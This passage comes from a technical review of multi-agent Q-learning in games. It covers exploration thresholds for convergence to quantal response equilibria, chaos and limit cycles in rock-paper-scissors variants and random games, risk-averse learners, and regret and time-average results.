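Here δₖ is the influence bound for agent k alone, and G is the matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The number σ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. It is the largest factor, over all pairs of neighbours, by which the sum of the first agent's payoff matrix and the transpose of the second's can stretch a vector. In matching pennies the two matrices cancel and σ is 0, so any positive T is enough, whereas the influence condition requires T > 2. The earlier *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) contains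 only the neighbourhood condition.

The printed proof of the influence condition works only if δₖ is the same for all agents. The condition is still correct when the δₖ differ, but the proof then has to weight agent k by 1/δₖ in the monotonicity sum. The eigenvalue condition holds more widely than stated. Its bound requires only that no pair's stretching factor exceeds σ, so different links can have different games. Since the largest eigenvalue is never greater than the largest number of neighbours, the eigenvalue condition can always replace the neighbourhood condition.

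The table shows the eigenvalue condition for σ = 2 in three kinds of network. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours; in a star, one central agent is every other agent's only neighbour; and in a complete network, all agents are neighbours.

| Agents | Ring | Star | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Adding any number of agents to a ring therefore does not raise the exploration rate that guarantees convergence, whereas each agent added to a complete network raises it by 1.

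Hussain and colleagues tested this with two three-action games. One, with σ = 2, is a network version of Shapley's game, which is known for making fictitious play cycle. The other is an almost zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which ties pay 0.01 to one player and −0.05 to the other, giving σ = 0.04 (the paper prints 0.05). With 15 agents, play settled at a lower T in the ring than in the complete network. They then varied the number of agents and looked for the lowest T at which play settled from ten starting points. As the number of agents grew, this threshold stayed flat in the ring, rose linearly in the complete network, and rose more slowly in the star. It also rose more slowly in the near-zero-sum game than in Shapley's.

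The same conditions apply to random networks. If each pair of agents is linked with a fixed probability, the number of neighbours and the required T both grow in proportion to N. If the probability instead falls like 1/N, the network becomes sparse and the average number of neighbours stays constant. With 1,000 agents and five neighbours on average, the best-connected agent typically has 13 or 14. For σ = 2, the neighbourhood condition requires a T of about 14, compared with 999 in a complete network. The required T still rises slowly with N, because a larger network is more likely to contain an unusually well-connected agent, and an agent with m neighbours makes the largest eigenvalue at least √m.

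### How loose the conditions are

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 6, 0, 3 and 2, the largest influence is on the reward for stag, which falls from 6 to 0 if the other agent switches to hare. The published condition therefore requires T > 6. At T = 6, each agent hunts stag with probability 0.526 and earns 2.86 on average, barely more than the 2.75 it would earn if both agents chose each action half the time. But the game has a single rest point whenever T is above about 0.73. Near that threshold, the agents hunt stag 98% of the time and earn 5.84 on average.

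Part of this gap arises because the published condition counts influence that has no effect on learning. When the other agent switches from hare to stag, the reward for stag rises by 6 and the reward for hare rises by 1. A softmax learner responds only to the difference between the two rewards, so adding 3.5 to both payoffs in the second column leaves the dynamics unchanged. The payoffs become 6 and 3.5 for stag and 3 and 5.5 for hare. A switch by the other agent now changes either reward by 2.5, and the condition falls to T > 2.5.

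A better version of the condition makes this adjustment unnecessary. Let D be the largest change that one opponent can cause in the difference between the rewards of two of an agent's actions. The proof above still works with D in place of 2δ, which gives

T > D(N − 1)/4.

In the stag hunt, D is 5, so T must exceed 1.25, the same limit the two-action analysis gave for any game with these values of a and c.

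| Condition | T | Probability of stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, original payoffs | 6 | 0.526 | 2.86 |
| Published, after adding 3.5 to the second column | 2.5 | 0.597 | 3.19 |
| Based on D | 1.25 | 0.866 | 4.88 |
| Actual (approximate) | 0.73 | 0.982 | 5.84 |

For networks, the largest eigenvalue of G replaces N − 1 in the improved condition. No general condition based only on D and the network can guarantee convergence at a lower T. If each agent has two actions and earns 1 for every neighbour it matches, then D = 2 and the condition requires T to exceed half the largest eigenvalue. Below that value, the QRE in which everyone chooses evenly is unstable, and agents that start near it drift towards agreement on one action. The stag hunt has a lower threshold than the condition requires because agents at its QRE do not choose evenly, and so react less strongly to each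 other.

Learning in games that cycle can also converge well below the published threshold. In the ring game with payoffs of 1 and 2 for mismatching, the influence bound is 2, so the published condition for three agents is T > 4. Each agent's payoff depends only on the agent before it, and D is 3, so the improved condition is T > 0.75 for a ring of any length. If all agents learn equally fast, the linearised equations show that the QRE becomes stable at T = 0.356 with three agents, 0.586 with five and 0.712 with fifteen. Adding agents raises this threshold towards a limit of 0.729, so the improved condition is nearly exact for long rings.

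### Lowering exploration step by step

Since the conditions are only sufficient, agents can often explore less than they require. This matters because the gain from deviating at a QRE can be as large as a fixed multiple of T, and because total payoffs in randomly generated games tended to fall as exploration rose. Hussain and colleagues propose the following scheme for lowering T while play remains stable:

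1. Give every agent an exploration rate that meets one of the conditions, and let the agents learn until they reach the QRE.
2. Calculate how much each agent could gain by switching to its best action, using the exact formula given earlier.
3. Lower T slightly for the agent with the largest potential gain, and let all agents learn again.
4. Check whether each probability has stayed almost constant over the last few hundred steps. If so, return to step 2. If not, stop and keep the last QRE that passed the test.

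The agents still learn independently, but a central coordinator has to see all their strategies and set their exploration rates.

To pass the convergence test in the experiments, the final 500 steps had to vary by less than one part in 100,000. With five agents in the ring game, the potential gains fell until the test failed after about 60,000 steps. In a version where the payoff for one of the mismatches was 4 instead of 2, the test failed after about 80,000 steps. Hussain and colleagues also ran the scheme for 150,000 steps on 500 random games, each with 15 agents in a ring, two actions and payoffs between 0 and 5. They report that it brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium in these games too.

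One can estimate the limit of this improvement for the five-agent ring game. At the starting value of T = 4, each agent could gain 0.20 a round by switching. At T = 0.586, where the QRE loses stability, it could still gain 0.09. If all agents have the same exploration and learning rates, the scheme can cut the potential gain by about half but cannot reduce it to zero.

The final stability test may also stop the scheme too early, because it can't distinguish play that is still settling from play that is cycling. Stability doesn't imply a good outcome either. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3, the scheme would in effect follow the principal branch, which leads to the hare equilibrium.

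### Large populations

A convergence condition that depends on the number of agents is impractical for groups as large as a city's drivers or a market's traders. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* replaces each agent in a network with a large population of regret-based learners. Members of a population start with different strategies, and each keeps an average of its past regret for each action.

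Two members of the same population face the same average opponents, so they add the same new regret differences to their averages, and the initial difference between those averages shrinks like 1/t. The paper proves that the variance of regret within each population goes to zero whatever the payoffs are, and calls this vanishing heterogeneity. Each population then behaves like a single Q-learner. The paper also proves that play in weighted potential networks approaches a connected set of QRE. Its simulations suggest that when there are several QRE, the initial diversity can affect which one the populations reach.

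The exploration conditions should therefore depend on the number of neighbouring populations, m, rather than the number of individuals. But m cancels out of the influence condition here, because members average their payoffs over the neighbouring populations instead of adding them up. Each neighbouring population has only 1/m of the influence, so the condition becomes T > δ. Averaging achieves this only by scaling down the payoffs from each interaction, which has the same effect as raising T.

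### Adding risk aversion

All the conditions so far depend on the size of the payoffs. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, avoid this dependence by making agents risk-averse as well as exploratory. Each of two players evaluates its strategy against the worst deviation from the other's expected play, after subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the deviation.

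If we treat each player's worst case as the choice of an imaginary adversary, the two-player game becomes a four-player game. Each player's interaction with its own adversary is zero-sum, so the payoff matrices cancel from the monotonicity condition. Only the penalty and the exploration term remain, and if they satisfy the condition, the equilibrium is unique for every payoff matrix.

The drawback of this independence is that if the payoffs grow while the penalty stays the same, the adversary's penalty for large deviations becomes small relative to the payoffs. The players then focus on their worst-case payoffs and largely ignore what the other is likely to do.

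Enough exploration does not satisfy the condition for every combination of penalty and regulariser, although Zhang and Mazumdar write that it does for the common ones. If the penalty is KL divergence and the regulariser is entropy, the condition fails near the boundary of the strategy space, because the penalty's curvature grows faster there than the entropy's. Replacing entropy with a logarithmic barrier solves the problem.

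They also extend the result to games with states, where a version of Q-learning converges if the agents discount future rewards heavily enough. The limit on the discount factor is

γ ≤ μ / (μ + 2L(√n₁ + √n₂)),

where μ measures how strongly monotone the game is, L how sharply the penalty can change, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actions. With two actions each and μ = L, γ can be at most 0.15, so a reward one round later counts for less than a sixth of an immediate one. The proof also requires a penalty that satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not.

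Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested risk-averse agents in larger environments. In one, two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid and play a stag hunt when they meet. They get 4 each for stag and 2 each for hare, and if they choose differently the stag hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. (The paper defines its parameter τ so that higher values mean more risk aversion, but describes the experiments the other way round.)

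In a single round with these payoffs, neither stag nor hare is risk-dominant, because both earn 2 on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Gonzales and colleagues nonetheless call hare the risk-dominant outcome. Hare's advantage for a cautious agent is its certain payoff.

Risk aversion helped agents when their partners behaved unexpectedly. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, the partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of the one it had learned. When it did so 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their original performance, while agents that explored without risk aversion kept less than 40%. A unique equilibrium was therefore not enough to make agents robust to such a partner.

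### Teams of language models

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of language models that solve problems together. Such a team may have several workable ways to cooperate, such as dividing up a task or debating a shared answer, and its work can become incoherent if its members don't settle on the same one. *DICE* treats this as a problem of multiple equilibria and adds entropy terms to make the equilibrium unique.

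Each agent has its own exploration rates, which can vary with the situation. The equilibrium is unique if the lowest of these rates exceeds a coupling constant, which measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives. As in ordinary games, a simple bound on the required exploration grows with the number of agents. Xie and colleagues therefore also analyse teams divided into clusters, for which the required exploration depends on the coupling within and between clusters.

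They built two systems on this principle. The first leaves the language models unchanged and learns Q-values for settings such as the sampling temperature and whether a model may use tools. It chooses among a few candidate settings by softmax, so the agents are softmax learners even though language models perform the tasks. The second fine-tunes the models themselves. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first system scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable methods that adjust prompts, and the second scored 8.5 points higher than comparable fine-tuning methods.

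Xie and colleagues say the uniqueness condition can be conservative for systems of this size, and they use it mainly as a design guide. The benchmark gains are evidence that the entropy terms help in practice, but they do not show whether the teams had a unique equilibrium.

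## Cycles and chaos

Play may still converge when exploration rates are below those that guarantee convergence. It always converges with two agents and two actions each, but the area argument behind that result applies only in two dimensions. With two agents and three actions each, the dynamics have four dimensions, one for each independent log-ratio.

Play can then approach a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby trajectories, or become chaotic. In the chaotic case, the dynamics repeatedly stretch a small cloud of starting points in one direction, squeeze it harder in the others, and fold it back on itself. The cloud's volume still shrinks to zero, but the set it settles on is usually a fractal with ever finer layers, and play moves over this set without repeating.

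### Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties

Sato and Crutchfield found both kinds of behaviour in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. In a tie, the first agent gets e and the second gets f, where e and f are between −1 and 1. The second agent's payoff matrix is the same as the first agent's, shown below, but with f in place of e.

| Own action | Other plays rock | Other plays scissors | Other plays paper |
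|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | e | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | e | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | e |

At every exploration rate, there is a QRE in which both agents play each of their three actions with probability 1/3. I will call this point the centre.

 To test its stability, suppose that both agents have the same T and α, and count time in units of T/α rounds. Let u and v be the deviations of the agents' log-probabilities from their values at the centre. To first order, a deviation of uᵢ changes the probability xᵢ by uᵢ/3, so the dynamics near the centre are

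du/dt = Av/3 − Tu and dv/dt = Bu/3 − Tv.

Each row of A and B is the row above shifted by one place, so the two matrices share their eigenvectors. One of these is (1, ω, ω²) with ω = e^(2πi/3). A multiplies it by e + ω − ω² = e + i√3, and B multiplies it by f + i√3. Along this vector, the system reduces to two equations with eigenvalues

λ = −T ± (1/3)√((e + i√3)(f + i√3)).

The complex conjugates are the other two eigenvalues. The centre is therefore unstable when

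T < (1/3) Re √((e + i√3)(f + i√3)).

The right side is always within 15% of |e + f|/6. Wins and losses cancel, so the game departs from zero-sum only through e + f, and the threshold grows roughly in proportion to that sum. If f = −e, the product under the root is −(e² + 3), so the root is imaginary and the centre is stable for every positive T, as the theorem for zero-sum networks implies.

Sato and Crutchfield used e = 0.5 and a memory decay of 0.01 for both agents. With β = 1, this corresponds to T = 0.01. The table compares their two simulations with the zero-sum case, where the outcome follows from the theorem.

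| f | Centre unstable below | Size of a small deviation after one turn, at T = 0.01 | Long-run play at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | T = 0.087 | 2.29 times as large | Limit cycle |
| −0.365 | T = 0.022 | 1.13 times as large | Chaos |
| −0.5 | Never | 0.90 times as large | Converges to the centre |

The game closer to zero-sum produced chaos, while the other produced a regular cycle. The distance from a zero-sum game thus largely determines whether the centre is stable, but not whether an unstable centre leads to a cycle or to chaos.

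The Lyapunov function from the zero-sum proof helps with play far from the centre. Let V be the sum of the KL divergences from the centre to the agents' strategies, and let τ = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ be the probability of a tie. In the derivative of V, the payoffs for winning and losing cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = (e + f)(τ − 1/3) − T(J₁ + J₂),

where J₁ and J₂ are the same positive entropy terms as before. The first term is at most |e + f|/4 times J₁ + J₂, so play converges from every interior starting point if T > |e + f|/4. For f = 0.025 this means T > 0.131. Between 0.087 and 0.131, the linearisation guarantees convergence only from nearby.

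The same equation also shows that agents that never settle in this game earn more in total than they would at the centre. If play keeps cycling or stays chaotic, V remains bounded, so its derivative averages zero in the long run. The agents' total payoff, (e + f)τ, must therefore exceed its value at the centre, (e + f)/3, by T(J₁ + J₂) on average.

### Lyapunov exponents and the route to chaos

Irregular-looking play isn't necessarily chaotic. The usual test is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two trajectories separate if they start extremely close together:

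λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln[d(t)/d(0)],

where d is the distance between them, taken as infinitesimally small, and t goes to infinity. A positive value for bounded play indicates chaos, because any error in the starting point grows exponentially until prediction fails. On a stable limit cycle the largest exponent is zero, and at a stable rest point with eigenvalues off the imaginary axis it is negative. There are as many exponents as dimensions, and they add up to the rate at which volume changes, which is −4T for two agents with three actions.

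Sato and Crutchfield kept e at 0.5, varied f from −1 to 1, and plotted the two largest exponents. The largest was positive over much of the range. By the formula above, the centre is stable at T = 0.01 only if f is between about −0.563 and −0.438.

In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield traced how chaos develops as exploration falls. They set e = 0.5 and f = −0.3, kept the second agent's memory decay at 0.01, and lowered the first agent's. With β = 1, each agent's memory decay is also its exploration rate.

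| First agent's exploration rate | Long-run play |
|---|---|
| Above 0.0550 | The centre is stable |
| 0.025 | Limit cycle |
| 0.021 | Limit cycle |
| 0.0198 | Chaos |

With unequal exploration rates, the eigenvalues become

λ = −(T_X + T_Y)/2 ± √((T_X − T_Y)²/4 + (e + i√3)(f + i√3)/9),

and they give the same threshold of 0.0550. (One sentence in the paper puts the unstable side above it, contrary to the paper's own analysis.) As the exploration rate falls further, the cycle undergoes period doubling: the loop closes only after two turns, then after four, and so on until it never closes.

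This final behaviour can take a long time to appear. When Sato and colleagues lowered the first agent's rate to 0.01, play took about 100 million units of time to reach its attractor, so a shorter simulation would have shown only the transient.

### Chaos without exploration

In a zero-sum game, chaos can last forever only if at least one agent doesn't explore. At T = 0, V stays constant, which leaves three dimensions for play. When ties had a payoff of zero, Sato and colleagues found that play wound around doughnut-shaped surfaces called tori, without chaos. With e = 0.5 and f = −0.5, some of the tori broke up and chaotic regions appeared between the others.

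In computations from six starting points with the same value of V, three trajectories were chaotic, with largest Lyapunov exponents of 0.036, 0.042 and 0.026 per unit of time. The other three had exponents below 0.001, consistent with motion on a torus. At an exponent of 0.042, a small difference between starting points grows tenfold about every 55 units of time. Whether the agents' play is chaotic therefore depends on where they start, even in the same game.

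Any positive T removes this permanent chaos, though play may still look chaotic for a while if T is tiny.

Without exploration, games that are not zero-sum behave differently again. For e = −0.1 and f = 0.05, play approached a cycle through six nearly pure outcomes:

1. Rock against paper
2. Scissors against paper
3. Scissors against rock
4. Paper against rock
5. Paper against scissors
6. Rock against scissors

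The agents took turns winning and stayed longer at each outcome than at the one before. When Sato and colleagues reversed the signs of e and f, the agents still moved towards nearly pure strategies, but in an irregular order. Exploration prevents ever-longer stays because it eventually keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

### Three agents and a stable equilibrium beside chaos

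Sato and colleagues also studied two games for three agents. In the Even-Odd game, each agent chooses heads or tails. Two agents win if the number of heads is even, and the third wins if it is odd. When all three choose heads and tails with equal probability, a small change by one agent does not affect the others' incentives, because the remaining agent's choice still makes odd and even equally likely. Each agent's deviation therefore decays at its own learning rate. A suitably weighted V also decreases at every other interior point, so play converges to this point from every interior starting point at any positive exploration rates. The game is not a network of two-player games, so the zero-sum theorem does not cover every game that converges.

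The dynamics of three-agent rock-paper-scissors are less well behaved. An agent gets 2 for beating both others and 1 for beating one, and loses the same amounts when beaten. Each agent has its own payoffs for ties. The centre is stable at every positive T, whatever the tie payoffs are, because to first order they add the same amount to the rewards of all actions.

At T = 0.01, Sato and colleagues found a limit cycle for tie payoffs of 0.5, −0.365 and 0.8, and chaos for 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. The agents in these runs stayed away from the centre, although they would have settled there if they had started close enough. A stable QRE therefore does not rule out chaos.

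The chaotic run had the following exponents, in thousandths per unit of time:

45.2, 6.48, −0.336, −19.2, −38.5, −53.6.

The exponents add up to −0.060, which matches the volume contraction rate of −6T. Two are positive, so errors grow in two independent directions. The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, called the Kaplan–Yorke dimension. The first four add up to 32.1, and adding the fifth, −38.5, would make the sum negative, so the estimate is 4 + 32.1/38.5 ≈ 4.8. The attractor spans most of the six available dimensions but has zero volume.

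### Random games with many actions

A few chosen games can't show how common chaos is, so in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) drew payoff tables at random for two players with 50 actions each. The tables stayed fixed while the players learned.

Their players use a form of experience-weighted attraction in which

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + rᵢ(t),

and choose by softmax(βQ). Every action's score changes each round according to its expected reward. This is the discrete-time form of the Q-learning dynamics, with T = α/β. The simulations used β = 0.01.

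This translation also changes the interpretation of Galla and Farmer's results. In the differential equation with a common learning rate, only exploration affects whether play settles. Galla and Farmer attribute convergence to short memory (high α), but they keep β fixed while varying α, so players with shorter memories also explore more.

The other parameter is Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs in the same outcome. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. Galla and Farmer studied the range between these values:

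| Payoff correlation | High T | Low T |
|---|---|---|
| Near −1 | Converges | Converges unless T is very low |
| Between −1 and 0 | Converges | Often cycles or chaos |
| Near 0 | Converges | Cycles or chaos over the widest range of T |

For exactly zero-sum games, the calculated stability boundary reaches T = 0, which agrees with the convergence theorem. The attractors had the highest dimension at a correlation of about −0.6 and a memory decay close to zero. Galla and Farmer write that they don't understand why.

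In the most complicated run Galla and Farmer illustrate, an action could be very likely for a short time and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs changed in bursts separated by quieter periods, much as prices do in financial markets. They suggest that such bursts may be a general feature of complicated games. The resemblance doesn't show that this kind of learning causes the bursts in real markets.

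They also conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. A player facing a simple cycle could predict the next move from a record of past play, but would need far too much data to do the same in high-dimensional chaos. The simulations used only one learning rule, so the conjecture remains untested for others. The dimension estimates are least certain for the most complicated attractors, because few of those runs met the accuracy criterion within a million steps, and Galla and Farmer left out the rest.

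Parameters fitted to laboratory experiments give some evidence on whether people might learn in the chaotic range. The pooled data suggest a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which is low enough for chaos in many of the random games. But the experiments used games with few actions, and a value of T is hard to interpret without comparing it with the size of the payoffs.

### More than two players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to p players, using the same learning rule and continuous-time limit. They simulated games with two to five players, starting each from 500 random points. The payoff tables grow so fast as players are added that they had to reduce the number of actions from 50 with two players to 4 with five.

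With low exploration, play was usually chaotic if payoffs were negatively correlated. If they were positively correlated, play reached one of many stable rest points, sometimes after a long period that looked chaotic. Limit cycles were common near the boundaries between these parameter regions. Sanders and colleagues report that most play that did not converge was chaotic, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about whether play converged, because they do not present the Lyapunov exponents they relied on.

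For uncorrelated payoffs and many actions, they could calculate the stability boundary exactly. The calculation shows how the players can destabilise one another. Let N be the number of actions and q = N Σᵢ xᵢ², which is 1 for an even choice and grows as a player concentrates on fewer actions. When the opponents are more concentrated, a player's expected rewards vary more between actions, and softmax makes the player more concentrated in turn. At a rest point these effects must balance:

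q = exp(q^(p−1)/T²).

This equation has a solution only if T ≥ √(e(p − 1)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A QRE still exists at lower T, but this calculation no longer describes it. In the simulations, play often failed to settle when T was below this bound.

Sanders and colleagues conclude that the unstable region grows without limit as players are added. This conclusion depends on how they scale the payoffs. They make individual payoffs larger as the number of players or actions grows, so that the expected rewards of a player's actions always have a standard deviation of 1 when everyone plays each action with equal probability. The next table undoes this scaling for games with ten actions.

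| Players | Critical T with their scaling | Critical T if individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.00016 |

If individual payoffs stay the same size, adding players lowers the critical exploration rate, because each action's expected reward is an average over so many combinations of the other players' actions that the differences between actions almost disappear. Adding players makes instability more likely only if each player's incentives stay about as strong as before. That may well be the case in a market or on a congested road, but it can't be determined from random payoff tables.

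With three or more players, even zero-sum games were chaotic over a range of positive exploration rates. This doesn't contradict the theorem for zero-sum networks, because payoffs in a typical random game depend on everyone's actions jointly.

### Shapley's game and three-player Matching Pennies

Two small games have become standard tests because so many learning rules fail in them. One is Shapley's game (1964), a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (2014) still described it as challenging for the best multi-agent learning algorithms, despite its apparent simplicity.

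The analysis of ties also applies to Shapley's game. Doubling its payoffs and subtracting 1 gives the earlier game with e = f = −1, where the centre is unstable below T = 1/3. Doubling the payoffs also doubles the threshold, so in Shapley's game it is 1/6. Gao and Pavel simulated the game at an exploration rate of 0.1, below this threshold, and play formed a cycle. By the payoff argument above, the agents in such a cycle tie less than a third of the time and so earn more in total than at the centre.

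In three-player Matching Pennies, the first agent wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. A successful agent gets 1 and an unsuccessful one gets −1. Swapping the labels of the second agent's actions turns this into a ring in which every agent wants to differ from the next, so the earlier stability condition for rings applies. The QRE, where everyone chooses evenly, is stable if

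1 + 1/T³ < (α₁ + α₂ + α₃)(1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + 1/α₃).

With equal learning rates, the QRE is stable only if T exceeds 1/2. But sufficiently unequal rates can make the right side of the stability condition arbitrarily large, so for any positive T, some set of learning rates makes the QRE stable.

Leslie and Collins used this kind of separation, with each player learning on its own time scale, to build an algorithm that converges in both games, where smooth fictitious play and most other adaptive rules fail. In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, they again found that giving players different learning rates can produce convergence where the basic algorithm fails.

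Unequal learning rates help because these cycles depend on delayed reactions. When all agents learn at similar speeds, each responds to what the others were doing a while ago, and they have changed strategy by the time it adjusts. A much faster agent has almost no delay. The slower agents then overshoot less because their opponent has already adjusted to them.

The linearised equations show how much this lowers the exploration rate needed for stability:

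| Learning rates | Three-player Matching Pennies | Shapley's game |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| One agent 10 times faster than the rest | 0.346 | 0.107 |
| One agent 100 times faster than the rest | 0.170 | 0.040 |

At T = 0.1, where Gao and Pavel found the cycle, one agent in Shapley's game would have to learn roughly 12 times as fast as the other. These figures guarantee only that play returns to the QRE after a small disturbance. Leslie and Collins's theorem is stronger, but it applies to their own algorithm.

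Unequal learning rates do not help in every game. In the game with two conformists and a contrarian, they could cause a cycle. A designer who wants to use them must therefore know enough about the game to decide which agent should learn fast, and must be able to set the agents' rates.

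## What holds without convergence, and what cannot be guaranteed

Even when play cycles or becomes chaotic, a Q-learner's long-run averages follow simple rules. Some of these rules limit its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy.

### Regret when exploration counts as a payoff

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a Q-learner's total regret stays below a constant in every game. They measure regret using the payoffs of the entropy-adjusted game, which include the entropy term.

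The proof compares the agent's strategy x with any fixed strategy x′. Along the Q-learning dynamics,

d/dt KL(x′‖x) = −(α/T)(x′ − x)·(r − T ln x).

Because entropy is concave, the product (x′ − x)·(r − T ln x) is at least uᴴ(x′) − uᴴ(x), the amount by which x′ would currently do better than x. So whenever x′ would do better, the agent's strategy moves closer to it. If the agent starts with an even choice among n actions, integrating over τ rounds gives

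Rᴴ(τ) ≤ (T/α) ln n.

With two actions, T = 0.5 and α = 0.1, total regret never exceeds 3.5, however long the agents play. This bound holds regardless of how the other agents learn.

Leonardos and Piliouras justify the adjusted payoffs by arguing that exploration yields information, which has a value of its own. An agent that cares only about its rewards gets a weaker guarantee. The best fixed strategy in the original game can be a pure one, which has no entropy, while the agent's own entropy can be as high as ln n. Removing the entropy terms therefore adds up to T ln n per round:

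R(τ) ≤ (T/α) ln n + τT ln n.

Regret in the original payoffs can indeed grow forever, as it does when exploring agents settle in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The time-average identity

An agent's log-probabilities stay within fixed bounds. The average growth rate of xᵢ over τ rounds is [ln xᵢ(τ) − ln xᵢ(0)]/τ, so it must go to zero. Let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average over a long time. Averaging the Q-learning equation then gives, for every action i,

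⟨rᵢ⟩ − ⟨r̄⟩ = T(⟨ln xᵢ⟩ + ⟨H(x)⟩).

Subtracting this equation for action j from the one for action i leaves

⟨rᵢ⟩ − ⟨rⱼ⟩ = T(⟨ln xᵢ⟩ − ⟨ln xⱼ⟩).

At a QRE, payoff differences equal T times the differences in log-probability at every moment. If α and T stay constant, the learning dynamics satisfy the same relation on average over time, whether play settles, cycles or is chaotic. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/(ατ). In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3, the error is at most 0.003 after 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1, provided the agent starts within its long-run range.

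The identity also determines regret exactly. In the original payoffs, regret per round approaches

T(maxᵢ ⟨ln xᵢ⟩ + ⟨H(x)⟩),

which is a time-averaged version of the formula for an agent's potential gain at a QRE. It therefore has the same ceiling, T·W((n − 1)/e). This is lower than the bound of T ln n.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent would gain by committing to one action in advance while the others follow the distribution. For example, two agents in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3 produce such a distribution if they alternate together between stag and hare. Each earns 3.5 on average, but would earn only 2.5 by committing to stag or 3 by committing to hare.

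If every agent's regret per round goes to zero, their average joint play approaches the set of these equilibria. For Q-learners, it approaches a set of approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than T·W((n − 1)/e) by committing to an action. This result holds in every game, but it is much weaker than convergence to a QRE. In the example, each agent hunts stag half the time, but if they did so independently, they would not be in equilibrium, because each would do better to hunt hare.

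*Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) shows that in a two-player constant-sum game, if neither agent could have gained more than ε by committing to a fixed strategy, their average strategies form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε. This explains why replicator learners in matching pennies, whose total regret is bounded, reach the Nash equilibrium on average while their play cycles around it. The result adds little for Q-learners with positive T, because their play converges in these games anyway.

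Leonardos and Piliouras note that in the class of smooth games, every approximate coarse correlated equilibrium achieves a guaranteed share of the best total payoff. This class excludes games whose equilibria differ widely in quality, such as those where temporary exploration can cause unlimited losses.

### Why average play is usually not a QRE

In a network of two-player games, an action's average reward equals its reward against the neighbours' average play. The identity then looks almost like the condition for a QRE, except that it contains the average of ln xᵢ instead of the logarithm of the average xᵢ.

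Suppose an agent spends half its time at the strategy (0.9, 0.1) and half at (0.5, 0.5). It plays its first action with an average probability of 0.7. The average of its log-odds is (ln 9 + 0)/2 = ln 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. By the identity, the softmax response to the others' average play chooses the first action with probability 0.75, so the agent's average strategy is not that response. In general, this response is the geometric mean of the agent's strategies over time, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

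The two means agree if play converges. They can also agree by symmetry, for example in a cycle of Shapley's game in which all three actions play the same role. When three or more agents interact jointly, each agent's average rewards depend on how the others' strategies vary together, so even the geometric mean need not be a response to their separate averages.

The ring game with three agents and payoffs of 1 and 2 for mismatching shows how large the difference can be. In the limit as T goes to zero, with α fixed and equal for all agents, each agent always plays the action it values more, and the cycle has an exact solution. The cycle takes 3.48/α rounds, and each agent plays its first action 41.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% at the limit of the QRE.

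### When agents earn more by not settling

*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* gives a payoff guarantee that can hold even if play does not converge. In a network of two-player games, if regret per round goes to zero and average play approaches an equilibrium, then the agents' total payoff, averaged over time, is at least their total at that equilibrium.

The proof compares each agent's average payoff with what it would have earned by playing its own average strategy throughout. An agent without regret must earn at least that much. In a network, this comparison payoff equals what the agent would earn if everybody always played their average strategies.

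The paper warns that an individual agent may still do worse than at the equilibrium. But the proof shows that this cannot happen in the long run if each agent's regret per round vanishes, because the comparison with the equilibrium holds for each agent separately.

Its main application is to monotone games, where the average play of replicator learners converges to the equilibrium. But in a monotone network game, agents whose play never settles average no more than their equilibrium payoffs. Payoff differences in such a game match those of a weighted zero-sum network, so the weighted total payoff averages the same as at the equilibrium. Since each agent averages at least its equilibrium payoff, each must average exactly that.

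Agents that explore usually don't meet the condition on regret, but the time-average identity replaces it. Weighting the identity for each action by the agent's average strategy gives, for agent k in any network,

⟨uₖ⟩ = uₖ(average play) + Tₖ Σᵢ Cov(xₖᵢ, ln xₖᵢ),

where Cov is the covariance over time. It is positive whenever the strategy keeps changing, because ln x rises with x. Every agent whose strategy keeps changing therefore earns more than it would if all agents always played their average strategies. Whether it also earns more than at a QRE depends on how average play compares with the QRE.

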